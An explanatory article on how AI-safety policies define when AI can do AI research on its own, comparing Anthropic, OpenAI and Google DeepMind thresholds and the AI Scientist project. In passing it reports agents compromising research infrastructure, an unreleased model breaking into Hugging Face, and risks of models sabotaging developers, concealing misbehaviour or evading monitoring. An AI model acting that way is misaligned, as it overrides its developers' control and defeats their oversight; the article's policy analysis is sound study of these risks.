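# Defining when an AI system can do AI research on its own

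## What AI research involves and what a threshold condition must do

AI research and development (AI R&D) is all the work of making AI systems better or safer, from choosing questions to running experiments and judging results. People directed every step for most of the field's history, but AI systems now do a large and growing share of the work at the companies that build them. Some of those companies and some outside researchers have proposed rules that take effect once AI can do this work without people. Each rule depends on a threshold condition, which is a statement about an AI system or its use that triggers a set response, such as a safeguard, a report or a pause, once it becomes true. A good condition is hard to write, mostly because "AI research" covers many jobs and "can do" can mean several different things.

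### From an idea to a new model

Suppose a researcher at an AI company suspects that a language model would learn more from the same text if it were trained on the easy passages before the hard ones, rather than in random order. The company has perhaps forty other ideas to test and enough spare chips for five, so somebody has to rank them. To design the experiment, the researcher needs a way to score text for difficulty, a small model to try the method on, and a second small model that gets the same text in random order. The researcher also has to decide, preferably in advance, how big a gain would be worth pursuing. Somebody then has to write the code that sorts the text and find any bugs in it, such as one that drops every thousandth document.

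Running the experiment can be as simple as starting a program, but at large scale it means spreading the job over many machines and watching for signs of failure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes this as tricky work that relies on rules of thumb and improvised repairs. Somebody then reads the results. If the model with sorted text scores one per cent higher, that could be luck, a side effect of another bug, or a real gain that vanishes in a bigger model, and checking each explanation takes more computing power. If the gain survives, the company still has to decide whether to use the method in the training run for its next main model, where a mistake costs far more than in a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of AI use inside the company that makes ChatGPT, treats that last step as the goal of the process and notes that a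 failure at any earlier step can hold up the rest.

Researchers have not agreed on how to divide AI research into stages. Chan and colleagues use four stages, which are choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing results. The research group Epoch AI uses six, which OpenAI lists as decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks those six into more than sixty tasks and grades how far AI has automated each one. It is modelled on O\*NET, a database of American jobs. O\*NET's entry for computer researchers includes tasks such as "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which is too vague for tracking automation. Epoch AI's "run" category, by contrast, distinguishes between monitoring training runs, maintaining the computer clusters and keeping finished models available to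 users.

Dividing AI research into fine-grained tasks matters because automation has been uneven. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses a coarser split between engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding what to try, interpreting the results). The AI researchers whom Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* expected engineering to be easier to automate. That has mostly held up. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's categories in 2026, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. But automation is also uneven within engineering. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for November 2026, in which agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. So the claim "AI can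 do AI research" is neither true nor false until the person making it lists the jobs it covers.

### Why proposals single out this capability

Most rules about dangerous AI capabilities concern what a person could do with a model, such as making a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rulebook for catastrophic risks, includes AI research because automating it could by itself speed up AI so much that every other threat the policy covers develops very quickly.

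Faster progress leaves less time to notice and correct problems. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting danger "adaptation lag". Developers may not have time to test new safety measures before the next jump in capability makes them obsolete, and governments may not know that a jump has happened. When the paper was written, the American and British testing institutes examined models only before external release, so they could completely miss an advance that stayed inside a company.

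There is also reason to expect safety work to fall behind. A company can see fairly quickly whether sorted text raises a test score, but it is much harder to tell whether the same change made the model more inclined to conceal misbehaviour, especially if the model conceals it well. Chan and colleagues argue more generally that safety may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure. They add that automated researchers would produce more code and more decisions for people to review, possibly at companies with fewer reviewers.

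Automated researchers could also work on safety, and OpenAI gives this as one of its reasons for building them. It also wrote in September 2026 that it could not assume safety would keep pace. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was at the same time calling for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

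The worry about speed rests on a feedback argument. Better AI systems find improvements to AI software, those improvements produce better AI systems, and those systems find the next improvements sooner. A company can also run many copies of an automated researcher at once, day and night, which it cannot do with people. At its extreme, this process is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors that then do the same.

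The main doubt is about computing power, because a test of the sorted-text method needs the same hours on the same chips whether a person or an agent orders it. Suppose the test takes ten days, eight for human work and two for running on the chips. Agents that do the human part ten times faster cut the total to 2.8 days, which makes the test about 3.6 times faster. Even if agents did the human part instantly, the chips would still need two days, so the test could never be more than five times faster. This is Amdahl's law, which says that if a share *p* of the time speeds up by a factor *s*, the whole speeds up by 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). If the company's chips are already busy around the clock, faster agents may only add to the number of tests waiting to run.

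OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink, and Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck in this way. Such bottlenecks limit the acceleration of AI research but don't rule it out, since some improvements reduce the computing power that later experiments need. Chan and colleagues think at least some speed-up is plausible. Clymer and colleagues propose safeguards against the danger of such acceleration, but accept that rapid improvement from software alone may never happen.

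### Statement, test and consequence

A company might adopt a rule that it will record everything its AI agents do once an agent can test a new training method without help. This rule has a statement (the agent can test a method without help) and a consequence (the recording). It has no test for whether an agent has that ability, so nobody could tell whether the rule applied at a given time.

A threshold condition must be worded so that careful readers interpret it the same way. "Without help" might or might not allow a person to restart a crashed machine, and "can" might mean once or nine times in ten. For example, version 3 of Anthropic's policy referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean either AI capabilities improving twice as fast or researchers becoming twice as productive. These differ because doubling research output with the same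 stock of chips will usually yield less than twice the progress. Anthropic clarified the definition in version 3.1.

A test specifies what evidence would settle whether the statement is true and who weighs that evidence. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with automatic scoring, are the obvious candidate, but Epoch AI explains that they are only proxies, because adapting a small model is very different from coordinating five projects across a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed its thresholds. It relies on written analysis and argument instead, and concedes that different parties may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

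That difference has already shown up. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with access to extensive non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, a conclusion Anthropic had not reached.

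The consequences of reaching a threshold vary even more than the tests for it. At its threshold for automated R&D, Anthropic commits itself to pursue the relevant goals on its published safety roadmap, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Its separate recommendations for the whole industry are much more demanding. Clymer and colleagues attach no binding consequences to their two thresholds, which they describe as "communication tools, not triggers for action." Instead, they recommend measures that developers should have in place by the time AI reaches the thresholds, which makes each threshold a deadline. This is sensible because they estimate that most of the measures take more than two years to prepare, but a deadline works only if somebody can predict when AI will reach the threshold, whereas a trigger requires somebody to notice that it has.

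### Capability, use and effect

A threshold condition can be about a system's capability (what it is able to do), its use (what people permit and assign it to do), or its effect (what its use has done to the pace of progress or to human oversight). Because these tend to rise together, people can easily write a condition about one when they are worried about another.

The sorted-text company could have the capability, the use or the effect without the other two. Its best system might be able to take a training method from first idea to final verdict alone, but managers keep it off the research computers after a security scare. The company then has the capability without the use or the effect. In a second case, managers assign a weaker system every such test and let it proceed without sign-off. It gets many verdicts wrong, staff quietly redo the work, and the company's models improve at the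 old pace, so there is use without the capability or the effect. In a third case, no system can manage a whole test and people approve every step, but a coding assistant lets them try three times as many methods, and the models improve faster as a result. A rule that requires an autonomous researcher would miss this third case, even though the company's progress has sped up.

Milder versions of these cases have already happened. In August 2026 OpenAI found preliminary evidence that a model it called Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and confined it to more secure research environments. Over the following week the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59%, although the model's abilities had not changed. In the same month OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work in its research organisation, and warned that overall progress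 would probably not rise in proportion to such figures.

Capability, use and effects also require different evidence. Chan and colleagues treat capability tests as leading indicators, which can give warning before a company relies on a system. To measure use, they would track how researchers spend their time and how often AI is involved in high-stakes decisions, but most of those records are held inside the companies. Effects are the slowest to appear and the hardest to attribute to a cause.

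A condition about effects therefore tends to be met late, unless it counts forecasts, as Anthropic's does. In a securities filing of 10 November 2026, which Zinner (2026) quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company declared its R&D threshold met based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold.

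Some conditions concern only permission. In 2024 an international group of scientists proposed a red line under which no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. A company could own an extremely capable system without crossing that line if it kept people involved. But as Clymer and colleagues point out, nobody has settled what counts as meaningful approval. Approval from a tired engineer who clicks "accept" hundreds of times a day would presumably not qualify.

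### Safeguard triggers and pause triggers

Most of the threshold conditions now in force appear in frontier safety frameworks, published policies in which developers tie dangerous capability levels to safeguards. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), three detailed examples existed by that November, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three named the threats they covered, including automated AI R&D, and set out when the company would test its models. They also tied capability levels to limits on release and to protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Seoul promises were voluntary, and developers can rewrite their own frameworks, as Anthropic has done repeatedly. Its July 2026 text is the ninth since 2023.

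A safeguard trigger lets the work continue under more protection, such as tighter security or closer monitoring. A pause trigger stops some of the work until something changes. A framework can include both. An early version of OpenAI's framework graded each model's risk after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model graded "medium" or lower, could keep developing but not release one graded "high", and had to stop developing one graded "critical". The pause depended on the safeguards as well as the capability, because a dangerous model with good enough protection would get a lower grade. The Seoul commitments likewise call for a halt only if safeguards cannot reduce the risk enough.

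Anthropic's policy used to follow that pattern more closely. In May 2025 the company described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It has since concluded that if one developer pauses alone, the least careful developers may set the pace. One narrow case in which Anthropic now promises to delay as needed is when it has, or will imminently have, a model past the R&D threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

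A trigger for safeguards can be vaguer than a trigger for a pause. If a safeguard trigger goes off wrongly, the result is some extra monitoring, so a developer can set it early and word it loosely. Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter measures attached, might be sensible. A false alarm on a pause trigger stops a research programme and may give a rival the lead, so people will dispute its wording closely. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic writes that a credible pause requires specifying what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

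A threshold condition must also specify which work must stop when it is met. In July 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks because its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, but other research continued. That pause was triggered by an incident rather than a capability threshold. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed.

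## Replacing a human researcher or a team

A replacement definition is a threshold condition that AI meets when it can do the job of a named kind of researcher or team. It is attractive because most people can picture a junior researcher more easily than "a high level of autonomy". Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all adopted some version of it, though the jobs they chose range from that of one beginner to that of an entire research staff.

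### What the companies wrote

In October 2024 Anthropic (2024) set a threshold for models that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The company would assess this "by performance on representative tasks". A model could also reach the threshold by dramatically accelerating AI progress. Either way, Anthropic would need at least its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard, one of its graded sets of protections. That standard is meant to protect against theft of a model's weights by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and employees, but not by a state that specifically targets Anthropic. Anthropic also expected to need a strong written case about the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals.

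In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold in two. The criterion about doing a beginner's job became "AI R&D-4", which required ASL-3 security and the written case. The criterion about acceleration became "AI R&D-5", which required security strong enough to stop state attackers. Anthropic also dropped the phrase about representative tasks. Two months later it explained that the threat at AI R&D-4 was generally AI systems sabotaging the company from within, rather than somebody stealing the weights. Protection therefore depended mostly on the written case, because security against theft does little to stop a system that already has access to the company's computers.

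In version 3 of its policy, from February 2026, Anthropic stopped using a beginner as its benchmark. The new threshold covered systems that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of "large, top-tier teams", and its working test was based on the pace of AI progress. By version 3.4, in force from July 2026, Anthropic had brought back a test based on replacing researchers. It now also counts the threshold as met if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at costs within a factor of five.

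Google DeepMind's threshold is higher than replacing one beginner but lower than replacing the whole staff. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026), a model reaches "ML R&D automation level 1" when it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on improving AI capabilities, with "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". Google recommends "security level 4" for such a model, which may include isolating the weights and hardening data centres, because anyone with the model and enough chips might quickly develop far more powerful systems. It may accept a lower level that matches what other developers apply to similar models. Google must also approve a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases the model or uses it internally in a high-risk way, but it can continue developing the model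 without one.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement when its impact equals "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", measured against those researchers' 2024 baseline. The model doesn't have to replace anyone. A shortage of chips would limit AI agents, but it would also have limited a thousand extra engineers in 2024, so agents could match the engineers' impact while speeding up AI progress only modestly. The only safeguards listed for this level are security controls. OpenAI treats the threshold mainly as a milestone by which it should have made significant progress on the safeguards it will need at its higher "Critical" threshold.

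### OpenAI's intern and researcher

OpenAI has also used job titles to describe its goals, with no safeguards tied to them. In an October 2025 livestream, its chief executive set goals of building an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*).

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI declared the intern goal met. By "research intern" it meant a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Few human interns could do a skilled researcher's three-day task in three days, so OpenAI's definition is more demanding than the job title on the size of the task. It is less demanding on initiative, because a good human intern can take a badly defined question and work out what the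 supervisor should have asked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that OpenAI's count of agent workdays measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

The meaning of "automated AI researcher", due by March 2028, is less settled. Harvey described a system that handles entire research projects autonomously. According to Fortune (2026), it would be able to set its own research questions, which the intern cannot. The Decoder, drawing on an interview with Jakub Pachocki, described many agents working together to solve complex problems independently in mathematics, physics, biology and chemistry. In September, OpenAI described the researcher as advancing deep learning and alignment "under human supervision". A system could easily fit one of these descriptions but not another, so if OpenAI announces in 2028 that it has built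 an automated researcher, readers will not know from the name alone whether people still choose the questions.

### Taking the phrases apart

All of these thresholds compare AI with a company's own staff, so the same model could meet a threshold at one company and miss it at another. An entry-level researcher at Anthropic is presumably stronger than the average graduate, and only Anthropic knows what it asks of such people, so outsiders cannot check the comparison without its help. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes OpenAI for using no external evaluators for self-improvement when it documented GPT-5.5, although it used them for every other risk category it tracks. Google considers its own experience of speeding up research a fair guide to what its models can do, because it does not expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into AI research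 than it does.

Senior researchers do different work from beginners, as well as harder work. At the company that wanted to test sorted text, a beginner might write the sorting code, run the two small models and plot the results. Somebody more senior had already picked that idea out of forty, and would later decide whether the gain justified the risk of using sorted text in the main training run. Replacing only the beginner would leave people with most of the research judgement (the skill of choosing worthwhile questions and experiments and interpreting the results), while replacing the whole team would take much of it away from them. Even Anthropic's "entire set" of scientists and engineers leaves out the executives who divide the chips between projects.

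Google's phrase "any team" could mean that the model must be able to replace every team, including the best, or only that it must be able to replace at least one. Suppose Google has forty teams working on AI capabilities, and a model could replace only the one that shrinks finished models to fit on phones. That model would have reached the level under the second reading but not the first. Google's talk of catastrophe and rapidly improving systems suggests that it means every team, but Google should state this explicitly in a sentence that triggers exceptional security.

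The word "work" can also be read broadly or narrowly. Anthropic's 2024 phrase about representative tasks suggested testing a model by giving it the kind of assignments beginners get and grading the results. Without that phrase, the work might include everything a beginner does in a year, such as asking a colleague why a graph looks odd or gradually becoming a better researcher. Google's definition narrows the work differently, by excluding a model that could replace only the company's safety researchers. This makes sense if the worry is how fast capabilities improve.

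The "remote-only" qualifier excludes tasks that require a body, such as reseating a cable in a data centre or attending a meeting in person, so a model can meet the threshold without being able to do them. Tasks done through a screen still count, including persuading a sceptical colleague on a video call. The qualifier excludes little of an AI researcher's work, since most of their output is code, text and decisions.

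The wordings differ most clearly on cost. Suppose a researcher costs a company $400,000 a year in total, and a model could do the same job for $1.5 million. Replacing the whole research staff at that ratio would satisfy Anthropic's July 2026 limit but hardly Google's "approximately comparable". The 2024 wording included no price, so a model that cost $50 million a year would have counted too. Large bills are realistic. In mid-August 2026, by OpenAI's figures, its median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000, or about $150,000 and $1.75 million over 250 working days. Those agents were helping researchers rather than replacing them, but the sums show that a company would first have to settle some accounting questions, such as whether to count list prices or its own lower costs, and whether to include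 the salaries of the people who check the output.

Some limit on cost is reasonable, because a model that is too expensive to run many copies of will not speed up research much. But letting the AI cost up to five times as much as the humans it replaces is probably better than requiring it to cost no more than they do, because a company short of good researchers would pay extra for one it can copy.

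### Four hard cases

The word "fully" delays these thresholds more than any other word. Its effect is clearest for systems that replace only part of a job or only some people. The table applies four of the wordings, read as literally as possible, to four such systems.

| What the AI can do | One entry-level researcher (Anthropic, 2024) | Any team, at similar cost (Google, 2026) | An engineer for every researcher (OpenAI, 2025) | All researchers, within five times the cost (Anthropic, July 2026) |
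|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of a junior's tasks | No | No | Quite possibly | No |
| The job of every junior but no senior | Yes | No | Quite possibly | No |
| A junior's job, with a junior's supervision | Probably | No | Quite possibly | No |
| Half the job at superhuman level, none of the rest | No | No | Probably | No |

If a system does 95% of a junior researcher's tasks, and we assume for now that those tasks take up 95% of the hours, a company with 100 juniors could cover the remaining work with five people. Or, if it had enough chips, it could keep all 100 and do as much junior work as 2,000 people used to do. Either would be an enormous change for a research organisation, even though no job has been fully automated.

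The arithmetic holds only if the leftover 5% divides neatly, and it may not. In Epoch AI's interviews with AI researchers, participants said that forming hypotheses is quick and implementing them is slow, but that both are crucial. A task that takes two hours of a junior's week can therefore hold up the other thirty-eight. The essay *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that big research projects also contain a lot of "dark matter", work that fits no task category. If so, any list of a junior's tasks is incomplete, and 95% of the list could be much less than 95% of the job. This is a decent argument for the word "fully", which guards against declaring a job automated because AI can do the listed parts. But it also means that a company's supply of research labour can multiply before the threshold is met.

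A system that could replace every junior researcher but no senior ones would meet the 2024 wording exactly. How much it would speed up AI research depends on what was limiting the senior researchers. If they had ideas they lacked the staff to test, progress could jump. If they were already waiting for chips or had more results than they could interpret, an unlimited supply of junior researchers would mostly add to the backlog. The 2024 wording therefore works best as an early warning, and the safeguards Anthropic attached to it fit that role because they were demanding but stopped well short of a halt.

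Supervision is a harder case because junior human researchers also have supervisors, who set the problem, look at the results and step in when things go wrong. An AI that needs the same help has replaced a junior researcher, even though "fully automate" sounds as if no person should be involved. The July 2026 wording excludes such an AI because the supervisors are also researchers whom the AI must replace. Google's wording excludes it too, at least where the supervisors belong to the team.

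Judging whether an AI system needs more help than a junior researcher requires data on both. OpenAI found that, over six months, more than half of its agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one intervention. That rate could be better or worse than a human intern's, and finding out would require the same count for people. Even if each agent needs only as much supervision as a junior, the total grows with the number of agents. If each junior takes five hours of a senior's week, one senior supervising full time can handle eight juniors, but 800 agents with the same needs would require 100 seniors. A human junior also needs less help by the end of the first year, which may not be true of a model whose weights stay fixed.

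The system that is superhuman at half the job is the most realistic of the four. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes agents that proposed ideas, ran experiments and improved on their results, outperforming human researchers on the open problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The same agents might be hopeless at deciding whether that problem was worth a month of computing time. All three "fully" wordings give such a system no credit at all. In terms of time saved, that is too harsh but not absurd, because by Amdahl's law a researcher whose work is half automated can get through at most twice as much. But the law only covers time saved, and a superhuman researcher may find a method that people would have missed however long they worked. Only OpenAI's wording, which is about impact, could take this into account,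 but applying it requires someone to estimate what a thousand imaginary engineers would have achieved.

### The moving baseline

Replacement definitions also need to specify which year's job they refer to, because the job changes as AI takes over parts of it. Suppose a company adopts the entry-level wording in 2024, when its beginners spend half the week writing code, a quarter repairing failed runs and a quarter interpreting results. By 2026, agents write the code and repair the runs, so the beginners design experiments and check the agents' work instead. AI still cannot do an entry-level researcher's job, because the job now consists mainly of things AI is bad at. AI therefore seems no closer to the threshold, even though it has taken over three-quarters of the 2024 job.

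OpenAI's account of its own research staff shows the start of such a shift. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. In January agents mostly wrote code, but by August they were doing notably more run monitoring and technical support. OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

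In the extreme case, AI can never meet the condition while beginners have anything useful to do. Once they have nothing to do, the company stops hiring them, and there is nobody left to compare the AI with. The condition can also become too easy to meet. If beginners end up clicking "approve" on agents' output all day, a mediocre model could take over the whole job and meet the threshold.

The usual response is to fix a reference year, as OpenAI did with 2024. Anthropic's 2025 policy measured help with biological weapons against the online resources of 2023, and acceleration against the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024, but it set no reference year for the entry-level threshold.

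Using a fixed year as the baseline keeps the job from changing, but by 2027 nobody will be doing the 2024 job, so the company needs a good record of it. This could be a few dozen real assignments, with the hours they took and the marks a senior researcher would have given. Anthropic's "representative tasks" could have become such a record. The company must also keep the assignments out of its training data, or the model may have already seen the answers. Researchers in 2024 already used AI to write some of their code, so even this baseline is not purely human.

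A deeper problem is that AI might master everything the job involved in 2024 while progress stays limited by the new tasks that people took on in 2025 and 2026. A threshold tied to the 2024 job would then be met without the acceleration that people feared.

Whether the moving baseline is a defect depends on the threshold's purpose. It is tolerable in an early warning, since the response is extra security and a written argument. It is closer to being right in a condition meant to detect research without people, because if humans keep finding new things to contribute and the work suffers without them, AI is not yet doing the research alone. The objection is therefore serious for the entry-level wording but hardly applies to Anthropic's "entire set" wording, since a company cannot escape a test that covers all its research jobs by moving researchers into new ones. The drawback of the broad test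 is that it would be met late.

### Why Anthropic dropped the entry-level researcher

Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to act as though a model had passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was well short of it. At first, the company could rule out AI R&D-4 by showing that a model could not do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks on its own. Once models could do such tasks, Anthropic had to judge directly whether they could do the junior researcher's job, so any ambiguity in that phrase began to matter.

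On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". So it also published a report on the risk of the model committing sabotage, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Two weeks later, version 3 replaced the threshold.

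That complaint about subjectivity is the closest the policy's version history comes to explaining why Anthropic dropped this wording. The reasons Anthropic gave in version 3 apply to the whole policy. It worried about being the only company to pause, and it had found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid.

The subjectivity was real, but Anthropic caused some of it by deleting the reference to representative tasks in 2025 and never giving a year or a pass mark. It could have fixed these problems without moving the threshold from one beginner to large, top-tier teams. The new wording also proved no easier to apply. Anthropic had to clarify the pace test in version 3.1, and further discussion then raised the question of whether AI would cross the threshold if it only offset a slowdown from other causes. In July, Anthropic answered that it would not, and conceded that the threshold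 "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The larger drawback is the loss of the earlier threshold. A model that could replace every junior at the company, or do 95% of everybody's work, would have met or come close to the old condition but might be far from the new one. In practice the loss of protection may be small. By February 2026 Anthropic already had ASL-3 protections in place, so crossing AI R&D-4 would mainly have obliged it to write the case about misaligned goals, and it was already publishing something similar. Version 3 makes that kind of analysis routine, with a risk report every three to six months whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. Under version 3.4, however, outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model past the new, higher threshold and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk, or when the trust that helps oversee the company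 asks for it.

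## Carrying a research project from start to finish

An end-to-end definition is a threshold that AI meets when it can carry a research project from the question to the accepted result. AI could meet either this definition or a replacement definition without meeting the other. Suppose AI took over everything at a company with 100 researchers except deciding which results are real, a job that takes two people. It would have replaced 98 researchers, but no project could finish without a person. Conversely, a system that turned thirty ideas a night into thirty written reports, nearly all of them worthless, would complete whole projects alone but wouldn't replace any researchers.

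An end-to-end definition needs a standard of quality as well as a start and a finish. Systems have to be tested against it on whole projects, because a mistake at any stage can ruin the result. The definition is appealing because of the feedback argument for recursive self-improvement. When each round of improvement has to wait for a person's decision, that person limits the speed and has a regular chance to stop the process. Without that wait, people have to choose to intervene to slow or stop it.

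### What OpenAI and Anthropic mean by full automation

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework starts with an end-to-end definition of its "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement: the model must be capable of recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI equates with "fully automated AI R&D". The framework then defines that capability by two indicators, either of which is enough. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that such an improvement took 20 weeks in 2024. If a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls adequate for this level.

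Neither indicator depends on whether people are still involved. The superhuman agent is closer to a replacement definition with a very high bar, and the framework names no test for it. The lagging indicator is an acceleration condition, which AI meets by making AI progress faster by a stated factor. Say that people's decisions took two of the 20 weeks in 2024, the final training run took one, and other work took 17. If AI does those 17 weeks of work in one, a new generation takes four weeks. If OpenAI kept that up for several months it would have to halt, even though people still made every decision. A system that worked entirely alone but needed six weeks of chip time for each generation would miss the lagging indicator. (Some critics also object that a speed-up lasting several months comes too late to serve as a warning.)

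This wording may change. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, after one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, has a condition more directly about whole projects. A model in the framework's top tier for loss of control beats the best human experts "in executing most complex projects", works alone for long periods and can evade monitoring. Executing a project doesn't include choosing it, so a model could reach this tier while people still assigned all its work.

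In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", so the project ends with a new model. Anthropic says it has not reached that point. It distinguishes this from a future in which AI does most of the development but people still set research directions and judge results. Even in the fully recursive future, Anthropic expects people to put most of their effort into overseeing and verifying the work of a "virtual lab" run by AI. If each successor has to wait for a person to verify it, a strict reader could say that the process still depends on people.

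OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, lists among the company's goals building an automated researcher and "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop". If OpenAI achieves both, nobody will ever see the system work without people, so a condition about capability will have to rest on what the system would have done alone. A company could test this on small projects by having its researchers write down what they would have decided at each point, keeping those decisions from the system, and comparing the outcomes afterwards.

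### Where a project begins and ends

The company that wanted to test sorted text could give an AI system the idea (train on easy passages first), the problem (learn more from the same text) or only the aim (make the next model better). A system that can start from an idea but not from a problem passes only if the project begins with the idea. Anthropic describes a similar progression among its own staff, who begin by fixing a broken export button, later investigate why a network slows down, and at the most senior levels decide what a team should build next quarter.

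It seems fair to say that a project starts when the AI system is given the aim and budget that a company would give the head of a research team. Human researchers don't choose their employer's aims, so a definition that required an AI system to choose them would be stricter than the standard we apply to people.

Computing power raises a similar problem. If obtaining it is part of the project, the system has to persuade managers to provide chips, or buy or steal them. A system that could do everything else would then fail because it couldn't get chips. But people shouldn't make every decision about chips either, since choosing which five of forty ideas to test is a large part of research judgement. It would be better for people to set the total amount of computing power and for the system to decide how to divide it.

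Whoever designs the test also decides much of what the project will find. If a person has already chosen the two small models, the text and the gain that would count as success, an agent can try hundreds of ways to sort passages without ever checking whether the test makes sense. Requiring the system to design the test itself would exclude this agent, even if it found a very good sorting method.

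Acceptance is the most awkward boundary because, if it means acceptance by people, no system can finish a project without a person, whatever its abilities. One way around this is to distinguish judging a project from helping with it. An examiner who reads a finished paper and fails it has contributed nothing to the paper, whereas a supervisor who points out a missing comparison and sends it back has done part of the research. Picking the best of ten finished papers falls somewhere in between, and how to divide the credit for the chosen paper is a separate problem. A definition must also specify whether acceptance means that reviewers approved of the result or that someone repeated the experiment and confirmed it.

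The last possible endpoint is the training of the company's next main model. If the project ends with a comparison of two small models, a fairly modest system could finish it. If it ends when the company trains its next main model on sorted text, the system also has to work with production code and other teams' changes, and decide whether a small-scale gain is worth the risk. The feedback argument requires this step, because a discovery speeds up the next round of research only if it is used in a model. A definition of recursive self-improvement should therefore include this step, but an early warning could reasonably use an earlier endpoint.

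### The AI Scientist

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, worked with university researchers on one of the best-known attempts to automate a whole research project. The first version of their system, the AI Scientist, wrote and ran experiments and produced a paper in 2024, but a person had to write starting code for each new topic. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that does not need this code. It proposes ideas and searches the literature to check whether they are new. It then builds a working prototype, tunes its settings, runs the main experiments, and removes components one by one to see which mattered. At each stage it tries many versions of the code in parallel, discards or repairs those that crash or produce unreadable charts, and continues from the version that a language model rates best. Finally, it writes the paper.

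The team sent three of these papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from AI, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which was enough for acceptance and put it roughly in the top 45% of submissions. The other two scored too low to be accepted. The successful paper tested a way of training networks to handle new combinations of familiar parts, and reported that the method didn't help. The team then withdrew the paper, as agreed with the organisers in advance.

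Workshops are easier to get into than main conferences, with typical acceptance rates of 60–70% compared with 20–30%, according to The Decoder. The team itself judged that none of the three papers was good enough for a main conference.

No person edited the text, code or figures, but people made many of the choices. They supplied the workshop's theme, and after the system had generated about twenty ideas, they changed the instructions to get twenty more on practical applications. They picked three of the forty, had the system carry out each one several times, and submitted the best manuscript for each. Yamada and colleagues compare this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit, and point out that they could have avoided the final selection by sending every manuscript to reviewers, though the reviewers would then have done the selecting. The experiment also doesn't measure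 how often the system succeeds, because its purpose was to find out whether the system could produce even one acceptable paper.

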